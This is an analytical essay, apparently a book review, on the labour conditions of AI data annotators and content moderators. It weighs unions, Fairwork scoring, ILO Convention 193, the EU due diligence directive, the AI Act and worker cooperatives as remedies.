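The researchers say they studied organisers "across the tech supply chain", but most of their interviewees were full-time employees of technology companies. Only three worked for subcontractors of large technology firms, and two were organisers at platform companies. All the interviewees lived in the United States. Three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns, and the team left out some results that employers might use against unions. The study therefore shows how campaigns work from the inside, but not how often they succeed.

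Some interviewees had won higher pay, better health care, protection against dismissal or better severance terms. Others had lost everything they had built. One union dissolved after the company offered every employee money to leave, and most accepted. A start-up lost its funding once its union campaign became public, and management told staff that a vote for the union would probably put the company out of business. Several unions disappeared when a new owner bought the firm and treated the workers as new hires.

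American labour law excludes workers abroad from the group that a union can represent. At one company, the organisers failed to involve these colleagues in any other way, and management portrayed the union as hostile to them. One organiser called the failure to involve them a "huge error" that contributed to the campaign's defeat. Another belonged to a committee with members in nearly twenty countries, where a small scheduling mistake could delay work by a week. This organiser thought a joint strike in California and China would make a big difference, but believed that American law forbids it.

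Informal protest is easier. In 2018, some 20,000 Google employees in over 50 cities worldwide walked out after only days of organising. One interviewee said the walkouts brought no immediate material gains but inspired people at other companies to form unions. That has some value, but an annotator on a three-month contract may have left before seeing any benefit.

### Engineers and annotators

The interviews partly support the objection that engineers and annotators want different things. One contractor earned a third of what a colleague across the desk earned for the same work, and found it hard not to resent it. Workers in insecure jobs mostly wanted better pay and protection, while some of the better-paid wanted a say in what the company did. A former union organiser asked what solidarity means when conditions differ so much. Solidarity will be harder to build between workers in London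 and Kampala than between colleagues in one office.

Workers in different jobs can have different interests without those interests conflicting. A higher wage for annotators would take very little from an engineer's salary, and some engineers and full-time staff in the study had organised to support colleagues in worse jobs. A logistics worker welcomed office staff's support for a union campaign. Layoffs have also made engineers feel less secure, and several interviewees were unemployed.

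The Alphabet Workers Union, which organises at Google's parent company, advocates for American data workers. It and the nonprofit TechEquity produced a report on these workers' low wages, unpaid training time and lack of mental health protection, which the Communications Workers of America presents in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The union can draw attention to these problems but can't bargain over them, because it represents only a minority of Alphabet's workers.

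The objection seems right about strikes but less so about smaller kinds of help. Few engineers are likely to risk their jobs and visas over an annotator's hourly rate. They risk less by telling annotators which product their labels are for, or by asking management what the contractor pays.

### Whether AI is replacing the workers

A company that can automate a job doesn't need to move it to another country. A data analyst in Sum and colleagues' study had to spend more and more time labelling data for systems meant to automate the analyst's own work. The analyst then learned that hundreds of labellers in India on the same project had lost their jobs because the AI they had helped train no longer required their labelling.

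UNI replies that automation adds to the strain on moderators, because they still train AI systems, correct their errors and identify the most disturbing material. That may be true of the moderators who remain, but it does not establish how many will keep their jobs. UNI also has an obvious interest in arguing that its members are indispensable.

Evidence from 2026 on whether data work is disappearing is mixed. When Koebler visited Nairobi early that year, nearly everyone he spoke to had labelled data or moderated content, or knew someone who had, and his Uber driver did data labelling. This is only a journalist's impression from a few days in one city, but it suggests that the work had not vanished. New kinds of work have also appeared. Dachwitz describes a Chilean data worker, Susana Opazo, who films her own household chores so that companies can train robots on the videos. However, Sama's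 redundancies in April 2026 show how suddenly AI training work can end, though they don't show that software took it over.

None of this settles whether the total number of data workers is rising or falling. But a team's bargaining power depends less on that total than on whether the client can do without the team this month, which can change during a single contract. A new job in Santiago gives a labeller in Nairobi no leverage. Identity checkers have the most power today because their clients need answers within seconds, but that urgency also gives clients a strong reason to automate the work.

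Hollywood's screenwriters were in a stronger bargaining position than annotators. Gent points out that the screenwriters went on strike and won limits on AI in their contract, essentially by demanding its suppression, although he concedes that the agreement is temporary and "perhaps it's a stay of execution". Annotators can hardly demand the same, since their job is to produce AI. They could more realistically ask for longer contracts, notice and severance pay, and bargain for these before the model is finished.

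### Researchers and journalists

Data workers' organisations have benefited greatly from the work of academics and reporters, but they also have complaints about them. On 23 October 2026 the Data Labelers Association and Planetary AI, a project in Edinburgh, launched guidelines for people who study or write about data work. ISOC LIVE's event notice, *Confronting the politics of research and journalism on data work and AI* (2026), describes the guidelines as a response to "recurring harms" to data workers who take part in research and media investigations, but doesn't specify the harms. One possible harm, familiar from James Oyange's experience in Nairobi, is that employers may read press articles that name a worker.

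Some workers and researchers also object to how outsiders describe data workers. At the opening of Data Workers United, an American data worker complained that people assume they are poorly educated, although very many have degrees. Sum and colleagues warn researchers against treating workers in poorer countries as "illustrative cases" rather than people with knowledge of their own. *Feeding the Machine* is open to some of this criticism because three academics at British universities chose its stories and wrote its programme.

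Some researchers have tried to share that control. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) is part of a joint project with the African Content Moderators Union, intended to give workers practical ways to collect information for the union's campaigns. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, a DAIR project, data workers investigate their own workplaces and publish the results. Kinyua's account of the association appeared there, and she writes warmly of the researchers' help, which included regular meetings before the launch and the design of the flyers.

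## Changing company conduct through public pressure, law and worker ownership

The book's other three proposals rely on customers who care how a company treats its workers, governments that set minimum standards, and workers who own or help run the firm. None of these proposals depends on a union winning recognition first.

### How Fairwork scores a company

Fairwork scores companies out of ten, with two points for each of five principles: pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A company gets the first point for meeting a basic standard and the second for also meeting a stricter one. On pay, for example, it gets the first point if its workers earn at least the local minimum wage after paying their own work costs, and the second if they earn a local living wage. The researchers read public documents, interview workers and ask managers for evidence.

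A company's total score doesn't show which standards it meets. A company that scores five may meet the basic standard on every principle, or it may do well on contracts and management while paying less than the minimum wage. Someone choosing an employer would want to see the points for each principle.

Fairwork applies the same principles in every country. Graham told NU-Q Views that a worker in Germany doesn't deserve a higher standard than one in South Africa or India, though the amount that counts as a living wage differs.

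By July 2024 the project had scored almost 700 companies in 38 countries. Graham says many improved conditions to get a higher score. That is plausible, but he runs the project, and he doesn't say how many companies changed or how much their workers gained. Some improvements are also much cheaper than others, since a company can write a grievance policy quickly but has to pay a living wage every month.

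Fairwork's method works best where researchers can easily find the workers. Uber drivers can be found through the app their passengers use, but chatbot users don't know who labelled the training data. Outsourcing firms are usually reluctant to let Fairwork in. The Kenyan firm in the pilot did, and the visit showed that a firm's marketing of itself as ethical AI is a poor guide to its working conditions. Other firms may have concluded that it is safer to keep researchers out.

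Fairwork has therefore started to certify companies at the consumer end of the chain, on condition that they give researchers access to their suppliers. Graham wants these companies to write fair work principles into their supplier contracts, which would come close to the enforceable standard that the second proposal needs. Certification is voluntary, however, so a company with something to hide can choose not to apply.

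### Companies that can ignore their customers

Muldoon and his co-authors concede in the Los Angeles Times that some companies will be able to "inoculate themselves against consumer pressure". They don't name these companies, but annotation firms are obvious candidates because they sell to other companies. A passenger in a driverless taxi, for example, didn't choose who labelled the street videos. Facebook's users don't pay Meta, so they can't withhold payment, although advertisers can.

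Large buyers are better placed to put pressure on companies. For example, a university buying chatbot subscriptions for 30,000 students can ask for proof of suppliers' working conditions before it signs. Graham has this kind of purchasing condition in mind.

The anti-sweatshop campaigns that Graham cites had an advantage that AI campaigners lack, because a shirt carries the brand's name and usually the country where it was sewn. Even so, the garment industry's strongest agreement came only after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. More than 200 brands then signed an accord on fire and building safety with global unions, including UNI Global Union, which now supports the moderators' alliance. The unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke its promises. The accord made factories safer but did not set wages.

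This precedent suggests that campaigners should ask for a contract that workers' representatives can enforce. No lead firm is known to have signed one for data work. Moderators' trauma is also much less visible than a collapsed building, and non-disclosure agreements hide it further.

### Rules where AI is sold

Graham expects the binding rules of the third proposal to work better in rich countries than in Kenya or the Philippines, because a company can move data work much more easily than it can move its customers. If the European Union attaches conditions to doing business there, Meta cannot replace the European market with another like it. Graham argues that few AI companies will want to give up that market.

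A law in the country where the work is done can also hold the wrong company responsible. The Kenyan government has proposed making outsourcing firms liable for their employees' claims. Workers would then know whom to sue, but an outsourcing firm that has just lost its main client may have little money. If the law made that firm the only one liable, it would also weaken the moderators' argument in court that Meta is their employer too.

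In 2024, Muldoon and his co-authors suggested that an ILO convention and the EU's supply chain directive might do better. Governments have since adopted a convention, but the EU has greatly weakened its directive.

### The ILO convention on platform work

The International Labour Conference, the ILO's yearly meeting of governments, employers and unions, adopted Convention No. 193 on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. It is the first binding global treaty on platform work. Its adoption was far from certain, because the first round of talks in 2025 had settled only about 15% of the text, according to Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour*. The United States voted against the treaty and the United Kingdom abstained.

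Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists data labelling and content moderation among the online tasks the treaty covers. Coverage seems clear for someone who labels images at home through a task platform, but much less clear for a moderator in an outsourcing firm's office. The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) defines a digital labour platform as an entity that uses digital technology and automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid work at a customer's request. An outsourcing firm whose managers hire staff and set shifts looks more like an ordinary employer, although it would come closer to the definition if software assigned the tasks.

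Moderators could instead argue that Meta is the platform and the outsourcing firm an intermediary. The definition of an intermediary includes firms in a subcontracting chain. De Stefano, a Toronto law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, welcomes this in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (2026) because such chains can blur responsibility. But the chain must lead to a digital labour platform, and Meta could answer that it runs a social network and only buys moderation for it. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* notes that the treaty formally applies to platforms, so staff of conventional organisations may face similar software with weaker safeguards. The question seems to be open, and it matters a great deal for moderators in Nairobi.

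The rules on pay are the weakest part for data workers. States must ensure that platform workers who are employees get at least the applicable minimum wage, but they need only "give consideration" to the same rule for the self-employed. Labour Review counts this as a significant loss because it leaves freelancers on piece rates that can fall below the minimum wage. A state that ratifies must also take measures to ensure that platforms classify workers correctly, based mainly on how they actually work and get paid. De Stefano thinks this leaves room for laws that presume employment, whereas Labour Review argues that the words "among other elements" give platforms a way to avoid correct classification. Both readings are possible, so much will depend on national courts and legislators.

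Health protection is more promising. Workers may leave a situation they reasonably believe poses an imminent and serious danger to their life or health, and De Stefano applies this right to online workers faced with harmful content. A moderator could try to invoke it after watching a series of beheading videos. An employer would probably object that the harm builds up over months and is therefore not imminent.

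Before the vote, Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention*, asked for changes to the draft on behalf of data workers. The five authors, including Joan Kinyua of the Data Labelers Association, wanted an explicit mention of mental health, limits on non-disclosure agreements, pay for training and waiting time, and broader human review of rejected tasks, covering partially completed work and the ownership of what workers had produced. The final text mentions neither mental health nor non-disclosure agreements, and it doesn't define which hours count as paid work. It also requires states to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, a requirement that companies may cite to defend secrecy. It does give workers access to a review, as appropriate, when an automated decision withholds money due to them, which may help with some rejected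 tasks. A non-binding recommendation could have filled some of the gaps, but the delegates ran out of time to finish it.

The treaty comes into force twelve months after a second country ratifies it. No country appears to have ratified it yet. Even if two did so this month, it would not apply before December 2027. Governments can already use it as guidance, as the ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* explains, but this places no obligation on companies.

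Each state that ratifies the convention must apply it to platforms and intermediaries operating in its territory and to people who work there. For an annotator in Kampala, the obvious state is Uganda. If Uganda ratifies and its competitors don't, it risks losing work to them, as Graham describes. The convention would therefore help most if several countries that sell data work ratified it together.

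### How much is left of the EU directive

The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive fits Graham's argument better because it applies to large companies that sell in the EU, wherever their suppliers are. The EU adopted it in 2024 and cut it back through Omnibus I, an amending law that came into force on 18 March 2026, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026) compares the thresholds, and Linklaters' *EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* sets out the new dates and duties.

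| | 2024 version | After the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies | over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover worldwide | over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover worldwide |
| Companies from outside the EU | over €450 million turnover in the EU | over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| Companies must comply | in stages from July 2027 | from July 2029 |
| Workers' claims for damages | an EU-wide rule | left to each country's law |

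SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, counts 1,447 corporate groups that still meet the thresholds. Its *Updated Datahub shows 1,400 corporate groups covered by weakened CSDDD* reports that 974 of them are in the EU, 71% fewer than under the 2024 version, and that 182 are American.

The directive almost certainly still covers the largest AI companies. Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon each earn far more than €1.5 billion a year in the EU, and ByteDance very probably does too. OpenAI's position is less clear because it depends on the company's European revenue, and a company from outside the EU has to pass that threshold in two consecutive years. Among the outsourcing firms, Teleperformance is French and has hundreds of thousands of employees, so it far exceeds both limits. The directive would affect smaller contractors such as Sama mainly through their clients' contracts.

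A moderator could benefit in several ways. Companies must have a complaints procedure and take reasonable steps to prevent retaliation against people who use it. Unions can report a company to a national supervisory authority, which can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A lead firm may suspend a business relationship only as a last resort, and must first consider whether leaving would do clearly more harm than the original abuse. This makes it harder to drop a contractor in response to a scandal, but it does not stop a company from ending a contract for commercial reasons.

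A company has to provide a remedy only if it caused the harm or helped to cause it. If the outsourcing firm alone was responsible, the client's help is voluntary, so Meta would have a strong reason to repeat its argument from the Kenyan lawsuits that the contractor is responsible for conditions in Nairobi. To require a remedy from Meta, moderators would have to show that its targets, prices or software contributed to the harm.

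Companies also begin with a broad survey of where abuses are most likely and most severe, and examine only those areas in depth. Linklaters lists clothing, farming, mining and electronics among the typically risky industries, but not data work. A company could therefore overlook its annotators in good faith, which gives unions and researchers a reason to send it evidence early. A company may ask a supplier with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only if it can't reasonably get that information elsewhere.

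Individual workers lost the most when the EU removed the common rule on damages. Rühl (2026), in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, urges member states to let victims sue anyway and to ensure they can do so effectively in European courts. To sue there now, a moderator in Nairobi would usually need a defendant based in the EU, such as a European subsidiary, and a national law that supports the claim. France already has a due diligence law, under which a formal notice can be the first step towards court. The CGT's notice to Teleperformance in September 2026 may therefore lead to a court test sooner than the directive, which companies do not have to follow for another two and a half years.

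It may shrink further before then. In its 2025 trade deal with the United States, the EU promised that the directive would not unduly restrict transatlantic trade (García Esteban, 2026, *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed*). In August 2026, the United States complained that the EU had not kept its promises and threatened action (Wälde, 2026, *US threatens EU over its green reporting rules*). It wants the directive to apply only to EU firms (Abdulla, 2026, *US wants EU CSDDD to apply only to EU firms*). In November, American business groups called the directive a threat to the American economy and US sovereignty in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Trade Association Letter to Senate Leadership re EU CSDDD* (2026).

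If Washington succeeded, European law would no longer cover most of the lead firms in AI. It would still bind Teleperformance, a contractor, but not its American clients, who set the price. Graham was right that companies don't want to give up the European market, but he did not discuss that they might get their own government to negotiate the conditions of entry.

### The EU AI Act and a right to refuse

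The directive is about the people who make AI, but Muldoon has also written about people whose employers use AI to manage them, like the warehouse workers in the book. In *AI regulation in the EU and the world of work*, Moore, Petrucci and Muldoon (2025) examine the EU's AI Act, which treats systems that recruit, monitor, promote or dismiss workers as high-risk. Before using such a system, an employer must tell the workers it affects and their representatives. Official guidelines interpret "workers" broadly, so the duty also covers contractors, trainees and job candidates.

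The Act also bans systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers software that infers that an employee is sad, but not software that only detects that someone on a video is coughing. Countries and collective agreements can give workers stronger protection than the Act does.

When the article came out, most of the Act was due to apply from August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, including the duty to inform workers, until as late as December 2027.

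Moore and colleagues call the Act probably the strongest law of its kind, but they think informing workers is not enough. A warehouse worker who learns that software will time every movement is still under surveillance, and can hardly consent freely if refusing means losing the job. They want workers to have a right to refuse. They also complain that lawmakers never seriously discussed rejecting AI at work. They say the arrival of ChatGPT delayed the legislation but strikes and recessions did not, and they take this as a sign of whose interests counted.

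Their case against mere notification is convincing, but they don't explain whether one person could exercise the right to refuse, or what would happen to someone who refuses the only system that assigns tasks in the building. A collective right seems more workable. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance, so nobody has to refuse alone. The council can also negotiate conditions, such as accepting route-planning software only if managers don't use it to rank people. But most data workers in Kenya have neither a works council nor a recognised union to do this for them.

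### Cooperatives and seats on the board

The fourth proposal builds on Muldoon's earlier work. Before publishing *Platform Socialism* in 2022, he wrote two books on the German council movements, in which workers tried to run factories and politics through elected councils. Reviewing *Platform Socialism* for a London School of Economics blog, Mahnič explains that Muldoon wants society to own digital assets and control digital infrastructure democratically. Muldoon draws on the guild socialists of the early twentieth century, especially G. D. H. Cole, who wanted workers to run their own industries and distrusted a large central state.

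Muldoon proposes different forms of ownership for different services. He would keep taxi, food delivery and holiday rental apps as local as possible, and leave health care and social security to national governments. A platform cooperative, which belongs to the people who use it or work through it, suits a local service well. Taxi drivers in one city can own their app because passengers there don't need it to work anywhere else. Muldoon accepts that search engines and social networks are hard to break up without destroying what makes them useful. Mahnič wonders whether giving up some of that convenience might be worthwhile.

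Data work needs fairly little capital. A group of annotators with computers, a good connection and a client could form a cooperative and share the margin an outsourcing firm would have kept. Owning the firm wouldn't make the client pay more or give members work between contracts, but they could at least decide for themselves how many hours to spend on violent videos.

Building a large AI model is harder, because it takes chips and data centres that very few organisations can afford. Graham told NU-Q Views that even governments find it very difficult to develop their own AI, partly because it requires vast resources. A workers' cooperative would have to rent this infrastructure, very likely from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and would then depend on the companies whose power the authors want to limit.

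Giving workers seats on the board would avoid this problem because they would share control of a company that already has the data centres. Germany comes closest to what the authors want. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers' representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Shareholders still have more power because they can choose the chair, who has a second vote in a tie. The authors want equal power, so their proposal would require abolishing that vote or finding another way to resolve a deadlock.

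A harder problem is that data workers might not get a vote. If Meta's employees alone elected half of its board, the engineers would gain a great deal of power, but moderators at an outsourcing firm would gain none. The engineers' representatives might support better contracts for moderators, but might also vote to save money and protect engineers' jobs. The proposal would have to give outsourced workers votes too, or oblige Meta to employ its moderators directly, as SUPERRR Lab's workshop demanded.

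### Do higher standards cost poor countries jobs?

The most serious objection to these proposals is that companies may hire fewer annotators in Kenya or Uganda if better conditions make them more expensive, and these workers took the jobs because their other options were worse. Graham's answer is to apply the rule to the companies buying the work, because a company that has to pay for decent conditions everywhere gains less by leaving Kenya.

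This answers the fear of relocation fairly well, but it doesn't stop a client from buying less data work or automating more of it. A cautious company might also decide that suppliers in Kenya are too risky and send the work to a country with a better reputation. The risk to jobs depends on the measure. Under the ILO convention, states would apply their existing minimum wage, which should eliminate few jobs where employers obey the law. A demand for equal pay worldwide would be far more disruptive.

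The clothing industry offers some evidence on the effects of public pressure. In a 2010 study, the economists Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse compared wages and jobs at Indonesian firms targeted by anti-sweatshop campaigns in the 1990s with those at similar firms. Wages at the targeted firms rose considerably, and the study found no significant effect on employment. However, the targeted firms' profits fell, they invested less, and smaller plants became more likely to close.

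So campaigns can raise pay without destroying many jobs, at least for a time. This may not hold for data work, because annotators often produce data that makes their own task easier to automate, while shoe factories in the 1990s could not easily replace their workers with machines.
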